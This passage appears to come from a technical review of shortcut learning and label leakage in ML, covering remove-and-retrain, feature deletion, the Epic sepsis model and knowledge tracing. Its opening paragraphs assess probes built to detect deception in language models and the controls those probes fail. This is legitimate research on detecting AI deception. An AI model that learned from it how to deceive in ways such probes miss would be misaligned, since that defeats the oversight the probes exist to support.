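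A probe that follows a character's beliefs is arguably not necessarily wrong, because a character who sincerely believes the Moon landing was staged is not lying. This defense of the probe does not apply to the brackets test, which involves no character.

The new probe's training data included questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, so that correct answers broke the rules, and its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising. The 0.976 score is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. There are probably other shortcuts that nobody has controlled for. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up-question probe was nearly perfect on the brackets test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

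Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used the opposite kind of control, honest text that resembles deception. For example, the model was being sarcastic, translating someone else's lie, or reciting a lie as an actor in rehearsal. Two published deception probes often wrongly flagged this text as deceptive.

### Why an intervention has to follow

Neither an attribution nor a successful probe establishes that the model's answer would change without the feature.

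For example, Yoshida and colleagues used probes to read the direction of an arrow in the diagrams from the activations of Qwen3-VL 8B, with better than chance accuracy. But when they asked the model about the direction, it answered correctly only 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so it made little use of the information in its activations. To find out which signals did affect the answers, they corrupted the activations where the probes had been most accurate. This showed that the signals contributed to the model's answers for some properties of the diagrams, but not all.

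Gupta and colleagues argue that any claim about why a model behaves as it does needs an intervention of this kind, along with a check for side effects. They cite work in which researchers found a direction in language models' activations that seemed to control whether the models refused harmful requests. When the researchers removed that direction, the models stopped refusing. Scores on general tests stayed about the same, so the edit had not simply damaged the models.

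A failed intervention is harder to interpret because the direction that best predicts a behavior can differ from the one that best changes it. A probe may be a useful detector even if editing along its direction doesn't change the behavior.

The intervention for a shortcut in the input can be as simple as pasting the suspected tag into other images. Adebayo and colleagues did this to establish which of their models were spurious. After an attempted repair, the number of predictions the intervention changes is better evidence than a new heat map, because a heat map can improve while the model's behavior stays the same.

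## Deleting the shortcut from the data and reading the new score

Pasting a tag into a few pictures shows whether a model reacts to the tag, but not how much of the model's score depends on it. To measure that, a developer deletes the suspected shortcut, or everything except it, from a whole dataset and reads the new score. The three ways to do this measure different things.

| Experiment | What the developer does | Question |
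|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-only model | Trains a model on the marker and nothing else | Is the marker sufficient for a good score? |
| Test-time deletion | Removes the marker from the inputs of the finished model | Does this model rely on the marker? |
| Deletion with retraining | Removes the marker from the training and test data and fits a new model | What can a model learn without the marker? |

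### A strong marker and a subtle feature

Suppose half the patients in a dataset have sepsis. An antibiotic order matches the label for 95% of the patients in each group, so 95% of those with sepsis have an order and 95% of those without sepsis do not. A slow rise in temperature matches the label for 75% of the patients in each group. Among patients with the same label, the two features are independent.

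An order multiplies the odds of sepsis by 19 (0.95/0.05), and its absence divides them by 19. The temperature multiplies or divides the odds by only 3 (0.75/0.25). When the two disagree, the odds are still about 6 to 1 in favor of whatever the order indicates, so the best model always follows the order. Its accuracy is 95%, the same as for a model that uses the order alone, so the temperature seems worthless when judged by accuracy.

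Adding the temperature to the order raises the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.974. In a random pair of one patient with sepsis and one without, both have the order or both lack it 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). The order alone cannot rank these pairs, so each counts as half right. The temperature ranks them correctly with a probability of 0.75, a gain of 0.25 per pair, which adds 0.095 × 0.25 ≈ 0.024 to the AUROC.

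A model retrained without the order has an accuracy of 75% on the ordinary test, much lower than the original model's. On a shifted test in which orders are random, the retrained model still gets 75%, while the original gets 50%. The retrained model is better for an early-warning system, despite its lower ordinary score.

Test-time deletion is harder to interpret, because the original model still expects a value for the order. Its score for a patient is

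$$2.94\,m + 1.10\,s$$

where $m$ is 1 if there is an order and −1 if not, $s$ is the same for the temperature, and the weights are the natural logarithms of 19 and 3. The model predicts sepsis when the score is positive. The result depends on what the developer puts in the gap:

| Value of the order in the test data | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 95% | 0.974 |
| "No order" for everyone ($m=-1$) | 50% | 0.75 |
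| Halfway between the two ($m=0$) | 75% | 0.75 |
| Shuffled among the patients | 50% | 0.625 |

With "no order" for everyone, the score is never above −1.84, so the model classifies every patient as healthy and is right about half of them. It still ranks patients by temperature, as the AUROC of 0.75 shows, but its threshold is now too high. With the halfway value for everyone instead, each prediction depends only on temperature.

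The effect of setting the column to zero depends on how the column is coded. Zero is the halfway value in this coding, but it means "no order" if the column contains ones and zeros. Even the halfway value doesn't always solve the problem, because a decision tree would send it down one branch or the other.

### The employment tribunal study

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) ran all three experiments on decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which settles disputes between workers and employers. A useful model would predict a claim's outcome before the tribunal decides it. But researchers can rarely get the claim forms and the employers' responses, so they train on published judgments, which the tribunal writes after deciding. A judgment may state the outcome or hint at it, for instance with a statement that someone "failed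 to establish" an allegation.

The data contain 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, the model gets a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts that averages about 80 tokens (words or parts of words). Language models wrote both, and the prompt for the summaries was designed to keep outcomes out of them. The label is a win for the worker (39.5%), a loss (48.8%) or another outcome (11.7%), such as an order to submit more evidence. A language model labeled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert read the full judgments to label the 1,128 test claims. No case has claims in both sets.

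The best model was a linear classifier that used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. Its macro-F1 was 62.27 on a scale of 0 to 100. Two specialists in employment law who saw the same inputs scored about 51, and always predicting a loss would score about 22.

To find the shortcuts, the researchers asked DeepSeek, an open-weight language model, whether each phrase could plausibly disclose the outcome. DeepSeek did not see the classifier's weights or the labels. It marked 200 phrases (4%), including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". The experiments gave these scores:

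| Experiment | Macro-F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.27 | |
| Shortcut-only model (200 phrases) | 56.07 | −6.20 |
| Test-time deletion | 60.85 | −1.42 |
| Deletion with retraining | 61.62 | −0.65 |

Watson and colleagues conclude that the phrases are enough for strong performance, that the original model relied on them, and that a model can still find "genuine legal signals" without them. They also report that the marked phrases tended to have larger weights. All but one of their standard classifiers did better on the 289 test claims in which at least one of two annotators saw a leak.

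The shortcut-only result is the clearest of the three, but like any baseline score, it does not show that the original model used these phrases. Deleting the phrases at test time tests whether it did, and this lowered the score by only 1.42 points.

Losses this small could be noise. For an accuracy of about 62% on 1,128 claims, the standard error is 1.4 points, and macro-F1 is probably less certain because few claims have the label "other". Comparing two models on the same claims removes some of the noise. Even so, if one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the claims, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points. On that assumption, the loss after retraining is indistinguishable from zero, and the loss from test-time deletion is weak evidence that the model relies on the shortcut. Watson and colleagues do not report confidence intervals.

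The list of phrases is also doubtful. A law professor and a law PhD candidate checked 30 phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's categories (explicit leakage, implicit leakage and none). They agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, where tossing a coin would give 50%.

Watson and colleagues reply that the list of cues in such experiments need not be perfectly precise, as long as it covers most of the strong ones. This is reasonable, but their check can hardly measure coverage, because only ten of the 30 phrases came from the 4,800 unmarked ones. If 5% of the unmarked phrases revealed the outcome, that would be 240 phrases, more than the entire marked set, yet a random sample of ten would miss all of them 60% of the time.

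Some marked phrases may not be leaks. "Unauthorised deduction from" was among the strongest signs of a win, but it begins "unauthorised deduction from wages", a type of claim. A worker who has not received full pay would write it on the claim form before any hearing. If such claims succeed more often than others, the phrase is a legitimate predictor, and deleting it removes part of the core signal.

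The shortcut-only score suggests that the list contains more than obvious leaks. Suppose a model correctly labeled every test claim in which an annotator saw a leak, and guessed win or loss with equal probability for the rest. If each outcome's share were the same in both groups, the model's macro-F1 would be about 53. The shortcut-only model scored 56, so the 200 phrases probably also help with claims in which neither annotator saw a leak. Some phrases may be hints that the annotators missed, and others may be legitimate information, such as the type of claim.

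The score after retraining does not show that the model learned anything about law, because the test data are still summaries of judgments and the unmarked phrases may include substitute shortcuts. Three-word phrases also overlap. "The claimant failed to establish" contains three of them, and if a developer removes only the middle one, "claimant failed to", from the list of features, the other two are just as revealing.

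A shifted test would use documents from before the hearing. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights in which models did worse on such documents than on summaries of judgments. They point out that this drop is also ambiguous, because early documents may lack relevant facts as well as leaks. With hospital records, a developer can instead delete everything after a cutoff time without judging each phrase.

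### Remove and retrain

In images, the difference between the last two experiments can be enormous. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to test whether heat maps mark the pixels that matter. The usual test was to delete the highest-ranked pixels and see how far the model's accuracy fell. But accuracy might also fall because the damaged images look like nothing the model has seen before. They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

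1. Train a model and compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average color. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. For each percentage, train new models from scratch on the altered training images and test them on the altered test images. Hooker and colleagues trained five each time to average out chance differences.
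4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same share of pixels at random.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in the test images cut an ImageNet model's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. Models retrained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

By this test, three common kinds of heat map, including plain gradients, were no better than random choice at identifying important pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy heat maps, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did much better.

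The problem also occurs outside image data. In an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four carried information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 first. The original linear model soon lost accuracy, while the retrained models kept theirs until they began losing informative features too. All 16 features contained the same strong noise, and the original model had evidently used the uninformative ones to cancel it.

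The same procedure can test a suspected shortcut by removing the copyright tag, instead of the highest-ranked pixels, before retraining. If accuracy falls, the tag carried information that the rest of the image could not replace. If accuracy does not fall, the tag was either useless or redundant. Retraining produces a different model, though, so the result does not show how much the original one relied on the tag.

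Photographs are often redundant because neighboring pixels are so similar. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of the pixels from photographs of 200 bird species and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle. With 90% of the pixels missing, accuracy was 62.0% for random removal and 5.3% for the rectangle. A developer who erases most of a tag but leaves traces of it may therefore remove very little information.

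This also affects how well ROAR can compare heat maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved their scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring only makes the deleted regions more compact and cannot add information about the model.

### When the gap becomes a marker

Retraining on the altered images makes them familiar to the new model, but the model can also learn from the alterations. Suppose a developer paints a black box over every copyright tag. If most of the tags were on pictures of horses, most of the boxes are too, so a box predicts "horse" as well as the tag did.

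Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested how well a network can classify images from such gaps alone. They used heat maps to choose which pixels to delete from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, then trained a network on only the shapes of the deleted regions. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

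Their remedy is to fill the gap so that a model cannot easily recognize it. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbors, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbors get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the neighbors are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. A second network could spot pixels with a fixed fill color almost perfectly, but had much more trouble spotting pixels filled this way. For a copyright tag, another solution is to paint the same box on the same share of pictures in every class.

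A network can also learn to paint over shortcuts that nobody has marked. In *Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), a "lens" network alters each training image before it reaches the classifier. The lens is trained to make the classifier fail, with a penalty for changing more than a small share of the image, so it tends to remove small, highly predictive marks. The researchers added a dot to each CIFAR-10 training image, colored according to its class, and tested on images without dots. Accuracy was 28.5% without the lens and 70.5% with it, compared with 75.1% for a classifier trained without dots.

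The lens was less successful with a text watermark that covered the whole image. In a task with two kinds of bird, the lens raised accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0%, while a classifier trained without watermarks reached 78.9%. The method assumes that only shortcuts are small, which would be a dangerous assumption for an X-ray with a tiny fracture.

### Filling the gap without retraining

Retraining cannot show whether a particular finished model relies on a marker. Testing that model means deleting the marker from its inputs and putting in a replacement that does not itself change the prediction. Black pixels often change it. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50, a standard image network, increasingly predicted unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". It seemed to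 be classifying the pattern of black squares. Even removing the least relevant patches first changed many predictions.

They call this missingness bias. It also affects explanation methods that mask parts of the image. For ResNet-50, the regions that one such method picked out with different fill colors agreed with each other little better than random choices.

A vision transformer processes an image as a set of separate patches, so a developer can leave patches out instead of painting over them, which largely avoids the problem. Jain and colleagues reduced the bias in ResNet-50 by training with random patches missing, but that again produces a different model.

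The direction of the bias can matter a lot in medicine. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a model correctly classified as "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. A developer who masked a suspected shortcut in that scan could easily have concluded that the model relied on it.

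One method leaves the model unchanged and fits a linear correction to its outputs, so that its predictions for masked inputs match those for the originals as closely as possible. In the sepsis example, adding 2.94 to every score after setting every patient to "no order" would raise accuracy from 50% to 75%. This can fix a misplaced threshold, but it cannot restore information that the deletion removed.

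Another option is to run the model with several plausible values and average its predictions. For the sepsis model, that means predicting each patient's risk with and without an order and weighting the two by how common orders are among patients with the same temperature pattern. This also gives 75%, and it works with a decision tree because the tree is given only values that occur in the data.

### Correlated features

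The most common way to delete a feature from a table at test time is to shuffle its column among the records. The resulting increase in the model's error is called permutation importance. Shuffling uses only values that occur in the data, but it can combine them in impossible ways. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a dataset with columns for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men, and the model's predictions for them are meaningless because its training data contained no such records.

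One test of shuffling used simulated data with ten features whose true weights were known. Two features with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, shuffling ranked these two above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. In linear models, it ranked the features correctly because the true relationship was a straight line, so the models' predictions stayed accurate where they had no data.

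*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case. A model predicts $x_1 - x_2$, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and neither is related to the label. In real records the two cancel, so the model always predicts zero, and its average squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the match and raises the error to 3, so $x_1$ gets an importance of 2 even though it never affected a real prediction.

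*LUCID* (2026) defines permutation importance and two alternatives. Conditional permutation importance replaces a feature's value with one drawn from the values that are plausible given the record's other features. Leave-one-covariate-out importance compares the model with one that lacks the feature. The second model is usually refitted, which amounts to deleting the feature and retraining.

Drawing plausible values requires a model of how the features depend on one another. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) first rescale each column so that its values follow a bell curve. They then predict the column being tested from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original units. In an example with two columns correlated at 0.95, the new points stayed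 among the original ones.

These alternatives avoid impossible records, but they can make a marker with a near-duplicate look unimportant. For a linear model with a weight $\beta$ on a feature of variance $\sigma^2$, the formulas of Hooker and Mentch give these average importances, where $r$ is the feature's correlation with one other column:

$$\text{shuffling: } 2\beta^2\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{deletion with retraining: } \beta^2\sigma^2(1-r^2)$$

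When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the importance measured for one of them after retraining is 19% of what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For an exact duplicate, it is zero. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing correlated features together and then retraining.

Grouping features also matters for shortcut-only models, because features that don't predict the label alone can determine it together, like the code words in the artificial sentence pairs. When several columns come from the same suspicious source, such as the billing system, it makes sense to train one shortcut-only model on all of them.

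Shuffling is still the right test for a marker that will be unrelated to everything else when the model is in use. A copyright tag, for example, can appear on any photograph, so shuffling the tags creates the shifted test the developer needs.

### Reading the pattern of results

The table applies when all scores come from ordinary test data. "Large" means clearly larger than the variation across repeated training runs and test samples.

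| Shortcut-only model | Test-time deletion | Deletion with retraining | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good score | Large loss | Large loss | The model relied on the marker, and the other features cannot fully replace it | Compare both models on a shifted test |
| Good score | Large loss | Small loss | The model relied on the marker, but other features predict almost as well | Check whether those features are shortcuts too |
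| Good score | Small loss | Small loss | Other features contain the same information, or the model hardly used the marker | Delete likely duplicates together |
| Near guessing | Large loss | Small loss | The replacement value disturbed the model, or the marker helped cancel noise | Try other replacement values |
| Near guessing | Large loss | Large loss | The marker matters in combination with another feature | Train a shortcut-only model on the group |
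| Near guessing | Small loss | Small loss | There is no sign that the marker matters by itself | Test it together with related features |
| Any score | Small loss | Large loss | The retraining probably went wrong | Retune the settings and train again |

The last row holds because the original model already ignores the marker when every record has the same fill value, so retraining should be able to do at least as well. The tribunal results fit the third row.

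A large drop in score does not prove that the marker was a shortcut, since deleting the core signal would have the same effect. In the sepsis example, the 20-point drop after retraining is acceptable only because doctors will not yet have ordered antibiotics when they need the warning.

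## Removing outcome-revealing events from time-ordered records

In a record that grows over time, an event can nearly reveal the outcome because it happens after someone has recognized that outcome. For example, a clinician may order antibiotics after recognizing sepsis. A developer can remove such an event from the model's inputs, or leave the model unchanged and score only the predictions it made before the event, which researchers call censoring.

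Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics and a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) at 11:00, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at noon. A model that updates its risk score every 20 minutes raises the score sharply at 11:20. An evaluation that accepts any prediction made before noon counts this as a success, even though the doctor had already ordered the test and treatment.

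If the developer drops the antibiotic order and fits a new model, its score may still jump at 11:20, because the culture order is also in the record. Even if the model used only the patient's temperature, a prediction at 11:20 would come too late. Censoring the test records at 11:00 solves the timing problem whatever inputs the model uses, but it doesn't improve the model. It therefore makes sense to train without the event and test on the time before it. Cutting the training records at the first order ensures that no training example contains an order.

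### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes medical record software that serves 54% of US patients, according to a statement from its chief executive cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). In 2018 the company released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalized logistic regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights), and its inputs included antibiotics.

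The label had a similar problem. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at Michigan used a definition closer to the federal government's, gave the model no credit for alerts after a clinician had intervened, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

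In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how the score depends on the cutoff. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated four orders as signs that a doctor had recognized the illness: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, which often rises in severe infection. For each stay, they used the model's highest score before the cutoff. The hospital's alert threshold was 6.

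| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had placed any orders, the patients the model flagged had sepsis about as often as hospital patients in general, so the alerts were practically worthless. This is hard to see in the usual test, which counts everything before a patient meets the sepsis criteria, because in 84.8% of the sepsis stays at least one order came before the criteria were met.

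Kamran and colleagues also censored at each order separately. The AUROC was 0.53 before blood cultures, 0.61 before fluids, 0.49 before the first diagnostic order (a culture or lactate test), and 0.55 before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids).

We can't tell from these differences which input the model relied on. Doctors ordered fluids in only 29% of the sepsis stays, typically 4 minutes after the patient met the criteria, so censoring at fluids removes few predictions. The median blood culture came 46 minutes before the patient met the criteria, and the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before. Because the two are so close together, a cutoff at one also removes much of the time after the other. Kamran and colleagues suspect that using antibiotics as an input caused the poor performance, but they did not refit the model without that input.

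### Less data, or no doctor's orders?

A model that made no use of doctors' suspicions might also do worse when predicting earlier, because it would have less data. Among patients who developed sepsis, the median record contained 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria.

Using the highest score in each stay adds a second complication, because a patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. Suppose every score were an independent random number. If a patient with sepsis has $n_1$ scores and a patient without it has $n_0$, the patient with sepsis has the higher maximum with probability

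$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_0}$$

The median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for those without. In a typical pair, random scores over the whole stay would therefore rank the patient with sepsis higher 76% of the time. The median patient with sepsis met the criteria after only 5 hours, while patients without sepsis never meet them and so have no cutoff. Comparing 5 hours of scores with 86 would lower the figure to about 5%. The actual distortion is much smaller because real scores for the same patient resemble each other. But it still raises the AUROC for the whole stay and lowers the AUROC for the period before the criteria are met, so the fall from 0.87 probably exaggerates how much the model relied on orders.

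In the first of two checks, Kamran and colleagues divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by the number of orders in the record when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse when evaluated before the first sign of treatment than when evaluated before the sepsis criteria were met, but the gap shrank as the number of orders grew. This suggests that a lack of data was part of the problem. The check cannot completely separate the two causes, because the later cutoff still allows more data than the earlier one within each group.

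The other check is more informative. It used a simple comparison model based on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. That model's AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order. The Epic model's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47.

The comparison model did not use doctors' orders, so its drop gives an estimate of how much performance falls when a model predicts earlier. The estimate is rough because two models can need different amounts of data. By that estimate, timing accounts for more than half of the Epic model's drop, and the remaining 0.06 is the best evidence in the study that the model relied on doctors' orders. The cause matters less to a hospital, because either way the alerts were useless before doctors acted.

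### Version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They scored predictions up to the time each patient met the sepsis criteria, then scored them again with the cutoff at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came earlier. The last column of the table gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that caught 60% of the cases.

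| Health system | AUROC before criteria | AUROC before first order | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients. Its AUROC before the criteria ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and its positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%. Version 2 also did better than version 1 before the first order.

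Most alerts from version 2 were still false. A hospital had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The results also leave out some of the hardest patients, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet. This excluded 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site.

It is not clear that Epic dropped antibiotics as an input, so the improvement cannot be confidently credited to that change. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, from company documents, that Epic was "reducing its reliance on clinician orders for antibiotics", which could mean removing the input or only giving it less influence. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the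 inputs of version 2 still include medications given and procedures. Epic shares the full details only with its customers, so public sources do not establish that it removed any particular input.

Epic made at least three other changes at the same time. It replaced the linear model with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and it recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, which all four sites in Wong and colleagues' study had done. Any of these changes could have raised the AUROC. To isolate the effect of the inputs, someone would have to train version 2 twice on the same records, with and without information about orders, and evaluate both models on predictions made before the first order.

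Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86, within the range that Wong and colleagues found, so the model can apparently reach a high score without tuning.

That score again depends on taking a maximum. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the 8 hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score in the whole stay for the others. This discards any false alarms that patients with sepsis had before those 8 hours. The patients without sepsis also had short stays (median 4.7 hours), which left little time for false alarms.

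Tuttle and colleagues therefore ran a second evaluation on the same patients. Every hour, starting with the second hour of the stay, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were correct. When they simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, as hospitals often do, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, so the size of the drop varies widely between studies. A hospital that acts on individual alerts needs the AUROC for individual predictions as well as the one per stay.

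### When the definition contains the order

Censoring can leave a score unchanged because the definition of the outcome already includes the event. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if the patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis no doctor suspected therefore counts as not having it. Even for predictions made before the first order, the AUROC partly measures how well the model predicts doctors' suspicions.

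The alerts were also live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later made the patient count as a sepsis case. This would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced version 2, and all four sites had previously used alerts from version 1. These facts make a large distortion less likely but do not rule it out.

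Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running a locally trained version 2 without showing its scores to clinicians. They tested it on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system, using three definitions of sepsis. The definitions differ in which event sets time zero, the point at which the ordinary evaluation stops counting predictions.

| Definition | Main use | What starts the clock | AUROC | After censoring at cultures and antibiotics |
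|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 0.94 | Small drop |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | A culture or antibiotics | 0.89 | No drop |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | The earliest of a culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 0.85 | No drop |

Under Sepsis-3, the ordinary evaluation already stops at the first culture or antibiotic, so censoring at that point can hardly change the score. The same is largely true of the Adult Sepsis Event. The lack of a drop under these two definitions is therefore no evidence that the model works without doctors' orders. SEP-1 is a more useful test because it sets the onset time by the patient's condition, and the small drop under that definition is fairly reassuring.

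Under Sepsis-3, censoring at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, which looks much worse than the other results. This drop is hard to reconcile with Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly under any of the definitions.

A change in the group of patients might explain the drop in AUROC. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of correct alerts over all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, and this measure tends to rise when sepsis is more common in the group. The analysis may have kept mainly patients with a lactate order, who are sicker and harder to tell apart. The AUROC was also 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, without any censoring. Anyone who censors a test set should check that the same patients remain in it.

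### Misleading events in business processes

Companies also use time-ordered records to predict how a case will end, such as whether an insurer will accept a claim. Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and Maggi (*Explainability in Predictive Process Monitoring*, 2020) used explanations to find the events that lead such a model to wrong predictions, and then reduced the influence of those events. This raised accuracy on artificial and real logs. The original method needed some help from the user, but Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (*Explain, Adapt and Retrain*, 2023) later automated it.

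1. Train a model on past cases.
2. Run it on a separate set of cases and estimate the Shapley values of the features behind each prediction.
3. Select the features that are important when the model is wrong but unimportant when it is right.
4. Randomize the values of those features in the training data and train again.

Randomizing a feature before retraining has much the same effect as deleting it, because the new model has no reason to use it.

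In an example from Rizzi and colleagues, a noisy log leads the model to predict "accepted" whenever the company rejects a claim and later sends the customer a questionnaire. This pattern is hard to find if each feature records which activity occurred at one position, because a rejection at step 4 with a questionnaire at step 6 then looks unrelated to a rejection at step 5 with a questionnaire at step 9. The 2023 method therefore adds features for rules about order, such as "a questionnaire eventually follows every rejection". This feature is −1 if any rejection has no later questionnaire, 0 if the case contains no rejection, and otherwise the number of rejections. Randomizing this column removes the pattern wherever it occurs.

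The method finds events that lead to wrong predictions on the available data. It would probably miss an event that reveals the outcome, because such an event mostly produces correct predictions. If an antibiotic order matches the label 95% of the time, it will be important in many correct predictions, so step 3 will not select it. The claim example has the same problem, because once the company has rejected the claim, the outcome is settled and even a correct prediction is useless. Finding such events requires the time each one enters the record and a person who knows what it means.

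### One answer, several entries

In knowledge tracing, a model uses a student's earlier answers to predict whether the student will answer the next question correctly. Teaching software uses these predictions to choose exercises. Each question usually has tags for the skills it requires. For example, $4-2+3$ requires addition and subtraction. Because there are far more questions than skills, many models replace each question with one entry for each skill it requires, and all of these entries get the same label, which records whether the student answered the question correctly.

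This creates a leak. If a student gets $4-2+3$ right, the addition entry is "right", and a model that predicts the subtraction entry next can simply copy it. Badran and Preisach (2025), in *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings*, express the incentive as an inequality. If $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the labels of two entries, then

$$P(r_j = r_i \mid \text{history}) \geq P(i \text{ and } j \text{ belong to the same question} \mid \text{history})$$

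If two skills appear in the same question 90% of the time, copying the label is right at least 90% of the time. In real use, the student has not answered the question yet, so there is no label to copy.

One solution changes only the test. The usual "one-by-one" evaluation goes through the entries in order and gives the model all earlier labels, including those for the same question. An "all-in-one" evaluation censors the record at the moment the student answers, so the model predicts each skill using only the answers to earlier questions, and the predictions are then averaged. *Addressing Label Leakage in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2024) describes this as practical only for a single run on the final test set because it takes much more computing time. Developers who use one-by-one scores to choose between models during training may therefore pick the model that is best at copying labels from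 the same question.

Badran and Preisach also change the input. For each question, they replace the label of every entry except the last with a "mask" value, both in training and in use. The model still receives the skills, but it gets the answer only after it has processed the whole question.

To test this, they made a copy of ASSISTments2009, a dataset of students' answers from an online tutoring system, and replaced each skill with two near-duplicates. The students, questions and answers stayed the same, but every question now had at least two entries. They trained DKT and AKT, two widely used models, with and without masking. The table gives AUROCs from the all-in-one test.

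| Model | Original skills | Duplicated skills |
|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.699 | 0.631 |
| DKT with masking | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| AKT | 0.733 | 0.636 |
| AKT with masking | 0.754 | 0.755 |

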